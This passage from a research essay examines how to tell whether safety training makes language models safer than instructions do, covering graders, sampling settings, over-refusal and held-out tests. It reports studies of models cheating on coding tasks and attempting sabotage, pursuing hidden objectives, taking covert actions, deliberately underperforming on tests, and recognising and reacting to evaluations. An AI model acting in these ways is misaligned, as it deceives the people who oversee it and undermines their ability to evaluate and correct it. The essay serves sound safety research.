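The source of the training data is another confound. The fine-tuned models learned from the responses of GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, while the prompted models had only the constitution to work from. Some of the advantage of training may therefore come from the larger model's responses. Training each small model on its own prompted responses would separate this effect from that of training itself. GLM 4.5 Air also judged coherence, and it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based graders can introduce bias and circularity.

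They report almost no loss of general ability except with the "misaligned" character. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the "flourishing" character, whose constitution is supposed to make the model tell hard truths.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), a broader comparison of the same kinds of method, provides no evidence about training. It lists prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as methods for producing 50 behaviours, but reports results only for prompting and steering. An AI judge scored how strongly Llama 3.1 8B displayed each behaviour, from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than a one-line prompt for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 against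 89.1) and for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Steering also reduced the average coherence score to 49.3, from about 88 with prompts.

Bas and Novak didn't test what happens when someone contradicts the prompt, which probably explains why prompting looks so much better in their study than in *Open Character Training*. A short prompt is effective at producing a behaviour but, at least in small models, does little to maintain it once someone contradicts the prompt.

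### Long conversations and tool use

The studies here don't test the common and reasonable guess that a model gradually loses track of an instruction at the top of a long conversation, while training applies equally at every turn. The second-turn experiment in *Open Character Training* lasts only two turns and includes no prompted model for comparison.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of safety training can fail to carry over from chat to tool use, a weakness people expect of instructions. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes an experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, became misaligned more generally, and even attempted sabotage. Standard safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it kept up to 70% of the earlier misalignment on agentic tasks, where a model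 takes actions with tools. Safety training that included agentic prompts removed the problem.

So training doesn't automatically carry over from conversation to tool use, and a chat test would have missed this failure. Whether an instruction would have done better on the agentic tasks is an open question. To answer it, a study would have to take the model without the safety training, give it an instruction covering those tasks, and test it on them.

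### Situations that nobody named

An instruction that forbids help with malware does not mention forged prescriptions. Prompts can still affect behaviour they don't mention, though training might be expected to generalise better because it changes the model itself. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted their models with 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with anything harmful, yet the prompt improved the models' choices between better and worse responses in a test of harmlessness. Larger models benefited more.

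*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The model also became much more willing to admit hidden objectives in agentic tasks, which the training examples never mentioned. According to the November newsletter, 770 examples were enough. Interrogators then obtained between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden objectives, compared with none from the original model. The training changed only what the model admitted, and the model still pursued the objectives.

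*Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li) reports that the method also causes a model to make more factual errors on questions like those it was trained on. This is unsurprising, since half the training examples begin with a lie.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines whether an honesty instruction could have the same reach. Researchers took 32 models that were dishonest in various ways and fine-tuned them to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception, using data unrelated to the tests. According to the newsletter, average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts to the fine-tuned models raised it to 65%.

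The prompts therefore add 13 points to training. To calculate how much training adds to the prompts, we need the rate with prompts alone. The newsletter calls fine-tuning the best-performing intervention, which would put that rate at 52% or lower. If so, training adds at least 13 points to the prompts, and the two methods complement each other.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on models that had not been made dishonest for an experiment. Chinese developers train some models to censor politically sensitive subjects, so Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers tried several methods on 90 such questions. One was a system prompt that began "Be completely honest." They tuned its wording on ten other questions, so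 it was a reasonably serious attempt. Another prompt contained 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions. They also fine-tuned the models on general honesty data.

Fine-tuning and the prompt with examples were both among the most reliable methods, but the honesty instruction wasn't. No method removed every false answer. Some of the apparent advantage of training over instructions seems to come from the use of examples, which a prompt can also include. A study that compares training on hundreds of examples with a one-sentence instruction changes both whether the model is trained and whether it is given examples.

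It's also uncertain what honesty training teaches. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that included a control with false labels and tested for transfer on questions including those of Casademunt and colleagues. Training produced the same change in the model whether the labels were true or false. A gain on unfamiliar questions therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned to be honest.

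### Moving a prompt into the weights

Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt with models that could read only 8,192 tokens at a time, so the prompt took up more than half the available space before the user typed anything. Current models can read far more, but a long prompt still uses computing time and memory.

Their solution was context distillation, and the procedure is simple:

1. Choose the prompt, C, and keep a fixed copy of the original model, p₀.
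2. Take a passage X from a large collection of ordinary text. Give p₀ the prompt followed by the passage, and record the probabilities it assigns to each next token.
3. Give the same passage, without the prompt, to the copy in training, p_θ, where θ stands for its weights.
4. Adjust θ to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first, and repeat with more text.

The quantity that training reduces is

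L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as if a prompt were present, which is different from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list teaches the model that such lists are common, but doesn't teach it to begin its next piece of text with 64.

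The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many, but not all, of the tests. Both produced less toxic text than the original model, and by similar amounts at larger model sizes. Human raters chose the prompted model over the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

This training aims to reproduce the prompted model's behaviour. If it works perfectly, its replacement value is zero, because the trained model without the prompt behaves like the untrained model with it. The developer gets a shorter prompt and behaviour that persists without the instructions, but that behaviour is no better than what the prompt produced. Comparing the distilled model only with the original, unprompted model would attribute to training a gain that the prompt had already achieved.

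Meta used a simpler version for Llama 2 in 2023, generating responses with a short safety text in front of the request and then fine-tuning the model on those responses without the text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) extends the same idea. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, has the model reason about requests and respond, and filters the results. It removes the policy from these examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that the model learns both what the policy says and how to apply it. Finally, a scoring model that can read the policy rewards good responses during reinforcement learning.

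*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) explains why a developer would train a model on a policy instead of putting the policy in the prompt. Including a comprehensive policy makes the prompt long and the response slow, and the model may overlook the rule that applies.

Those claims are about what happens when the policy stays in the prompt, so the natural comparison is with the helpful model from the first step, given the same policy text in its prompt at test time. OpenAI could run this comparison unusually easily, since it has a model trained without safety data and already prompts a model this way to produce the training examples. The filtering and reinforcement learning could make the trained model better than the prompted one, so the result is harder to predict than with pure context distillation, where it is nearly certain. A fair test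 might need two versions of the prompt, one with the whole policy and one with only the relevant part, because OpenAI used the relevant part to write the examples but wouldn't know in advance which part applied to a real user's request.

The results in OpenAI's announcement don't include this arm. They compare o1, which was trained with the method, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 did better both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. This is good evidence that o1 was a safer product than the other three on those tests, but it doesn't show much about whether teaching the policy worked better than supplying it in the prompt, because the models differ in many other ways. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the attacks in these tests were designed against models without deliberative alignment, so attacks aimed at o1's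 reasoning might work better.

Later work has built on deliberative alignment. *GPT-5 safe completions* keeps its two training stages but changes the reward, which now penalizes the model more for more serious harm instead of scoring whether it refused. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also applied the method to covert behaviour such as lying and sabotage. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* uses a general anti-scheming text as the policy. Apollo Research describes the training environments as a narrow set, so the results are evidence about how well the training generalizes. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that covert actions by o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. To find out how much of this reduction required training, one would again put the anti-scheming text in the original o3's prompt.

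Pathmanathan and Huang found that training doesn't always remove a model's old behaviour, which can still appear some of the time. They trained six smaller models on the reasoning of seven stronger ones and sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests on which a model failed in a single attempt, more than half of its responses were safe. The unsafe responses tended to resemble the original model's output in the model's internal values. Choosing the response that least resembled the original model's output reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test.

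### What instructions do better

A developer can fix a gap in an instruction within minutes, but fixing one through training takes new examples, another run and another round of tests. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) argues that training is expensive to repeat and may not keep pace with new ways of tricking a model. The paper proposes a method that adds safety text to the prompt, so it isn't a neutral source, but its point about cost is hard to dispute. Zhang and colleagues add that rules differ between applications and change over time, so memorising one fixed set is inflexible. They present their prompting method as a complement to training.

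Instructions are also easier to inspect. Anyone who can read a system prompt can object to a line and propose a better one. Readers could do this with the honesty lines in Grok 4 Fast's prompt if xAI published them in full. Nobody can read a policy off a model's weights, so a prompt makes it easier to check whether the developer asked for the right thing.

Training's clearest apparent advantage is that its effects persist when the prompt changes, but they may not persist through more training. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that even harmless fine-tuning on a few examples can erode a model's safety behaviour. Companies routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes, so this can happen without an attack.

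It can also happen within the original developer's own process. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming* gives results for a version of o4-mini that received further training in general abilities after its training against scheming. In one test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the number of cases rose from 0 in 600 to 14 in 600, or 2.3%, which is a small increase but too large to put down to chance. The model didn't mention the policy it had learned in any of the 14 cases, and in a large proportion of them it reasoned about how the test would be graded.

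Later training does not alter the wording of an instruction, but it may change how the model responds to it. Developers who rely on either instructions or safety training therefore need to repeat the safety test after each new training run, and researchers who claim that a safety effect persists should report results from before and after such a run.

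## Which differences in testing can be mistaken for an effect of training?

If the decoding settings change from d to d′ between the test of the untrained model and the test of the trained one, the measured difference has two parts:

Y(w₀, p, d) − Y(w₁, p, d′) = [Y(w₀, p, d) − Y(w₁, p, d)] + [Y(w₁, p, d) − Y(w₁, p, d′)]

The first bracket is the effect of training, and the second is the effect of the new settings on the trained model. A reader who sees only the total can't separate them. Changing the grader, the filters or the test items creates the same problem.

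The effect of test settings depends on the model's weights, so researchers can't correct for a difference in settings by subtracting an estimate from another study. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on fine-tuned Mistral models.

### Temperature and repeated attempts

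At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks a less probable one, so a response can begin differently even when a refusal is the most probable opening.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). A grader labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed changed the label for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

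The average moves much less than this suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) tested 49 decoding configurations on two Llama 2 chat models. With one response per request, the share of harmful responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) tested temperatures up to 2, at which seven models kept an average of 91.9% of their temperature-zero refusals. On this evidence, a modest change in temperature is unlikely to explain a fall in the harmful share from 20% to 4%, but could easily explain one from 6% to 4%.

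The number of attempts can matter far more. Some tests take one response per request, while others take K responses and count the request as a failure if any of them is harmful. If each attempt has a chance q of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in K attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose the trained model in the hypothetical case has a 4% chance of responding harmfully to every request. With ten attempts each, it responds harmfully at least once on about 34% of requests, which looks worse than the untrained model's 20% on one attempt. If it instead always responds harmfully to 4% of requests and never to the rest, ten attempts still give 4%. The one-attempt average is 4% in both cases, so converting a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score requires results for each request.

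Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attack methods allowed one more attempts than the other. The first had 392 attempts at each request and scored 89%, while the second had one attempt and scored 31%. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Testers can remedy this by using the same settings, number of attempts and counting rule for both models, and by keeping every response so that others can recount. Larsen suggests one response per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

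Results also vary by chance between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeating the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model with different seeds gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Repeated tests of a single trained model wouldn't reveal this variation, so researchers should also repeat the training when they can.

### Length limits, templates and reasoning

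A limit on response length can cut off harmful content or stop a reasoning model before it answers, as it often did in the Harvard experiment. The grader then has to label an incomplete response. The same limit can also affect trained and untrained models differently, because a trained model that refuses in one sentence never reaches it, while an untrained one that writes long answers often does.

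The limit should be generous, and a study should count unfinished responses separately. It can then calculate the harmful-response rate twice, counting all unfinished responses as safe the first time and as harmful the second. If 5 of 100 responses are harmful and another 10 are unfinished, the rate is between 5% and 15%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculated bounds like these for unusable outputs in a test of AI agents, because the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models.

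A chat template is the markup that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Models learn to refuse within a particular format and may refuse less reliably in another. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics using five templates and then tested it with each of them. Using different templates for training and testing often reduced the loss of safety, particularly when only the test template contained Llama 2's safety prompt. In that case, changing the template also changed the prompt.

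The format used in training can also matter. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained on a larger model's outputs became useful sooner, but also became less safe sooner, when the training used chat format than when it did not. If safety training introduces a new template, researchers should test the weights from before and after training with both the old and new templates. They should also read the fully assembled input, since some templates insert a default system prompt.

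Whether a model reasons before it answers also affects its safety score, in ways that are hard to predict. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests and found that turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion model, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion model. But *SafeRBench* (2025), which also tested Qwen3, found that reasoning made mid-sized models safer and only the smallest and largest ones more harmful. The two studies used different tests, which may explain the disagreement.

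*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) sampled 32 responses with reasoning and 32 without for each request, using both harmful and harmless requests. The majority response stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, three of the four models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning changed how willing the models were to answer, but did not make them clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

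Researchers should therefore compare w₀ and w₁ in each mode. When the safety training itself teaches a model to reason, the reasoning is part of the treatment. The extra computation is still worth reporting, because the untrained model might also have done better with more computation.

### Filters and graders

Suppose a developer gives the model in the hypothetical case no safety training and instead adds a filter that blocks 80% of harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses falls from 20% to 4%, as it did with training, so an outside tester would see the same score either way.

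A filter's decisions can also differ a lot from those of the model behind it. Howard and colleagues tried two programs that screen requests before the model answers. On one test set of harmful and harmless requests, the programs flagged up to 77% of the requests that the model would not have refused. To support a claim about training, the developer should turn filters off for both models or record the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Outsiders usually can't do either with a commercial product.

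Graders make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when harmful responses are rare. Let h be the true harmful-response rate, t the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is, on average,

t·h + f·(1 − h)

If 4% of a model's responses are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses gives a reported rate of 8.4%. A grader that catches the same share but wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses gives 4.6%. Switching from the first grader to the second would nearly halve the reported rate, even though the model hadn't changed.

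Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two AI graders label the same responses from a range of open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, one put the harmful-response rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They nearly agreed on over-refusal, at 8.61% and 8.71%. (The paper also describes a check by hand of 50 cases where the graders disagreed, in which the human sided with one grader 47 times and the other 41 times. Those numbers can't both be right, since a human can agree with at most one side of a disagreement.)

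Keeping the same grader solves only part of the problem, because the shares of harmful responses (t) and harmless responses (f) that it flags as harmful can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems that both respond harmfully half the time. The grader is right 80% of the time on each, but it misses more harmful responses from the first and wrongly flags more harmless responses from the second, so the measured rates of harm are 46% and 60%. Safety training could cause such a difference by changing how a model writes, since *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that the error rates of safety graders shift with the style of the response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares AI graders with 6,442 human-verified labels and finds that, on responses to adversarial attacks, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

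The best remedy is to have people check a random sample of responses from each model, which gives separate estimates of t and f. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected rate:

h = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For the grader that reported 8.4%, this is (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 4%. The correction is unreliable when t and f are close, because a small error in either estimate then changes the result a lot.

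### Different base models

Comparing models with different bases, as the Harvard experiment did, can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Ri and colleagues applied STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning about a safety policy, to several models:

| Model | Harmful requests answered before STAR-1 | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% |

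Only a comparison between the trained and untrained versions of the same model measures the effect of the training. The training halved Qwen's rate, but comparing the trained Qwen with the untrained GPT-OSS would suggest that it does harm. Comparing the untrained Qwen with the trained GPT-OSS would suggest that the training helps, although it made GPT-OSS much worse. A difference in size between two models can also be mistaken for an effect of training.

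Comparisons between generations of a company's models have this problem and several of the others. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI tested six models for compliance with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The test used 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%.

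The 17-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking is much too large to be chance, and it's good evidence that the newer model behaves more as the current Spec asks. It is weaker evidence about training methods:

- OpenAI changed the Spec after it trained the older models, and says that some of the rise is expected for this reason. GPT-4o had to meet rules that didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. OpenAI also believes that the models genuinely improved, but doesn't say how much of the rise each explanation accounts for.
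- GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the top scorer, and models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and grading notes. Language models sometimes favour their own responses. OpenAI checked the grading notes against responses that people had labelled, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.
- GPT-5 Thinking reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't.
- The largest gap between the two, almost 30 points, was in the section on doing the best work, which has more to do with competence than with safety.

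OpenAI could address the first problem by rescoring every model on only the parts of the Spec that haven't changed since it trained GPT-4o. It could also put the relevant rule in GPT-4o's system prompt, to see how much of the gap comes from the model never having learned the rule. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is small enough to be due to chance.

### When capability passes for safety

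A more capable model may do better on a safety test simply because the test rewards knowledge or reasoning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how far common tests allow such gains to be presented as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. Each model's score on this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, served as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable of any two models always scores as safer, and −100% means that it always scores as less safe.

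| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81% |
| MT-Bench (quality of replies in conversation) | 79% |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | −67% |
| WMDP (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −81% to −88% |

The general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first three safety tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. About half of the safety tests in the study correlated highly with capability. A developer could probably improve scores on those tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

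A commenter called shash42 pointed out a weakness in the method under the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Newer models are more capable, but they've usually had more safety work too, so the two scores could rise together without capability causing safety. The correlation would then reflect the history of model releases more than the test. The co-author adamk agreed that the method doesn't establish a causal connection but defended it as a practical starting point. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that a high correlation matters little if all models score nearly the same, since nobody could then advertise a big improvement.

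Later work suggests that the choice of models affects the correlation between capability and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across an expanded set of 40, though the difference could be due to chance. More capable current models are also not reliably safer. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

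A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang, Han and colleagues examined, gives a model harmful tasks that require tools and scores how much of each task it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B got the best safety score, although it had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused the tasks, or it may have tried and failed. Safety training that damaged a model's ability to use tools would also improve its safety score. To rule this out, a study can count refusals and failed attempts separately and run harmless versions of the same tasks before and after training.

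### When refusal passes for safety

In R-Judge, another test in the same study, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The main measure is the F1 score. A program that always answers "unsafe", the equivalent of a chat model that refuses every request, scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

Within a single model, refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both increased as activation steering was strengthened to make a model refuse more. Similarly, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that an instruction that made nine models less likely to give in to harmful nudges reduced their response to helpful nudges by the same amount. Comparisons between different models show little sign of this relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation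 between over-refusal and harmful responses across 21 models (−0.03), and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports much the same for 72 models (−0.10).

Each model has a curve of possible results, from permissive to strict. Safety training can move a model along its existing curve, which an instruction might do just as well, or it can give the model a better curve. Comparing models at equal rates of over-refusal distinguishes these two effects.

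Suppose researchers measure over-refusal in the hypothetical case and also try a stricter instruction:

| Model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no instruction | 20% | 2% |
| Untrained, original instruction | 6% | 8% |
| Untrained, stricter instruction | 3% | 14% |
| Trained, no instruction | 4% | 11% |

The trained model's over-refusal rate is 11%, halfway between the untrained model's 8% with the original instruction and 14% with the stricter one. A developer could match that rate by giving the untrained model each instruction in half of all conversations. Harmful responses would then average 4.5%, only half a point more than the trained model's 4%. If the trained model's over-refusal rate were 5% instead, the developer could match it by giving the untrained model no instruction in half of all conversations and the original one in the other half. Harmful responses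 would then average 13%, nine points more than the trained model's 4%. The safety test alone can't distinguish these two cases, because the trained model's rate of harmful responses is the same in both.

This calculation measures replacement value, because the two models have different prompts. To measure added value, researchers would also test the trained model with each instruction and compare the two curves.

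A simpler rule is to limit how often a method may refuse harmless requests. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) treats a method as usable only if it refuses at most 10% of them. This excludes the worst cases, but it treats refusal rates of 1% and 9% as equally good.

When nobody has tried several instructions, a cruder baseline is still available: refusing requests at random. If a model has a harmful-response rate h₀ and an over-refusal rate r₀, then adding random refusals until over-refusal reaches r reduces harmful responses to h₀(1 − r)/(1 − r₀). Here is that baseline next to the results of Ri and colleagues for six training methods on Qwen3-8B, which started at 86.9% harmful responses and 6.0% over-refusal:

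| Training method | Over-refusal | Harmful responses | Random refusal at the same over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 35.0% | 34.7% | 60.1% |
| ThinkSafe | 44.6% | 30.9% | 51.2% |
| SafeKey | 28.0% | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| STAR-1 | 45.5% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| R1-ACT | 37.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| STAIR | 45.3% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

All six methods reduced harmful responses by about 30 points or more. But R1-ACT did only about as well as random refusal, and STAIR did slightly worse. RAPO and ThinkSafe beat random refusal by 20 points or more, so they taught the model something about which requests to refuse. However, random refusal is very easy to beat, and a good instruction would probably beat it too.

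Matching models on over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests the test contains. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3 8B refused more harmless requests than Teuken 7B, a European model, on OR-Bench (11.1% versus 4.6%) but fewer on XSTest, another over-refusal test (4.2% versus 11.1%). A study should therefore choose harmless requests that resemble what the model's users will ask.

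## Has the model become safer, or only better at the test?

If both models share a base, prompt, settings and grader, and over-refusal hasn't risen, then the training did reduce harmful responses on this test from 20% to 4%. The model may still be no safer in use, because training can also change how well a test score predicts behaviour elsewhere. This happens when the training examples resemble the test, when the trained model recognises the test, or when training makes bad behaviour harder for the grader to detect.

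### Training on the test distribution

Sometimes exact test items appear in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and a developer can prevent it by deleting the duplicates. Training on the test distribution is harder to avoid, and usually innocent. A developer who wants a model to refuse malware requests collects malware requests, and so do the people who build the test. Even if no item appears in both collections, they share topics, phrasing, length and format, so the model has practised on requests very similar to those in the test.

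Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the same problem for tests of ability in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that training on the test task, though not cheating, makes comparisons misleading because some models have had more of it than others. They correct for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. This is hard to do in safety research, where practice at refusing harmful requests is the treatment itself. Giving it to the control would remove the effect that researchers want to measure, so they mostly have to change the test instead.

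The size of the distortion depends on how similar the test is to the training data, compared with how similar real requests are. Let g_near be the gain from training on requests like the training examples, and g_far the gain on other requests. If a share s of the test items and a share u of users' requests are of the near kind, then

gain on the test − gain in use = (s − u)(g_near − g_far)

In the hypothetical case, if every test item is near, g_near is the full 16 points. If g_far is 4 points and a quarter of the harmful requests from real users are near, the gain in use is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 4 = 7 points, which is 9 points less than the gain on the test.

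This can reverse the comparison between training and an instruction. "Decline harmful requests" is general, and nobody fitted it to the test, so it might well achieve its 14-point improvement on both kinds of request. If so, the trained model does better than the prompted one on the test (4% against 6%) but worse in use (13% against 6%).

The usual safeguard is a held-out test, made of items that the developer keeps out of training. How much it proves depends on how the developer chose them:

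| Held-out items | What a gain on them rules out |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of the collection that supplied the training data | Memorising particular items |
| A different collection on the same topics | Learning one collection's phrasing and format |
| Kinds of harm that the training data omits | Learning a list of forbidden topics |
| A different activity, such as using tools instead of chatting | Learning to behave well only in chat |

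A random split is the most common way to hold out data and the weakest test, because the held-out tenth comes from the same distribution as the rest. The model can improve on that tenth even if g_far is zero.

Tests deliberately chosen to differ from the training have found some failures. In the experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research, misalignment persisted in agentic tasks after safety training. Anthropic found something similar in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), where training on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His remark is general and not a measurement, but he works at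 a company that does a great deal of this training.

Training can still be useful if the model fails a distant test. If most of a product's harmful requests are about malware, training on malware requests helps, and a test on them measures that help. The important distance is between the test and actual use. Distant tests are most informative about harms that nobody has thought of yet, because no near test can exist for them.

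A held-out test also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions of a model, even if none of its items enter the training data. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions, runs each on the same 100 held-out requests and releases the one with the lowest harmful-response rate. If all twenty have a true rate of 4%, the chance that at least one scores 1% or lower is about 84%. On a fresh test, the released version would still score 4% on average. Developers therefore need one set of items for choosing between versions and another that they use only at the end.

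### Recognising the test

Safety tests are often recognizable as tests. For example, the request may be unusually blatant, or an email revealing a way to cheat may arrive just when the model could use it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it matters here if it changes the model's behavior.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models in a simulated AI company, where they worked as research assistants and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. Anthropic also looks inside the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal values reviews each transcript of an automated audit,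 and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model.

| Model | What the testers counted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions of a possible test | 26.5%; 36.3% with reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | Mentions of a possible test | 12.7%; 17.1% with reasoning |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 32% |
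| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 43% |

The first two rows aren't comparable with the rest, since a model can mention a possible test and then carry on as if the situation were real. The results also depend heavily on the scenarios. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The research group Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in a test (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

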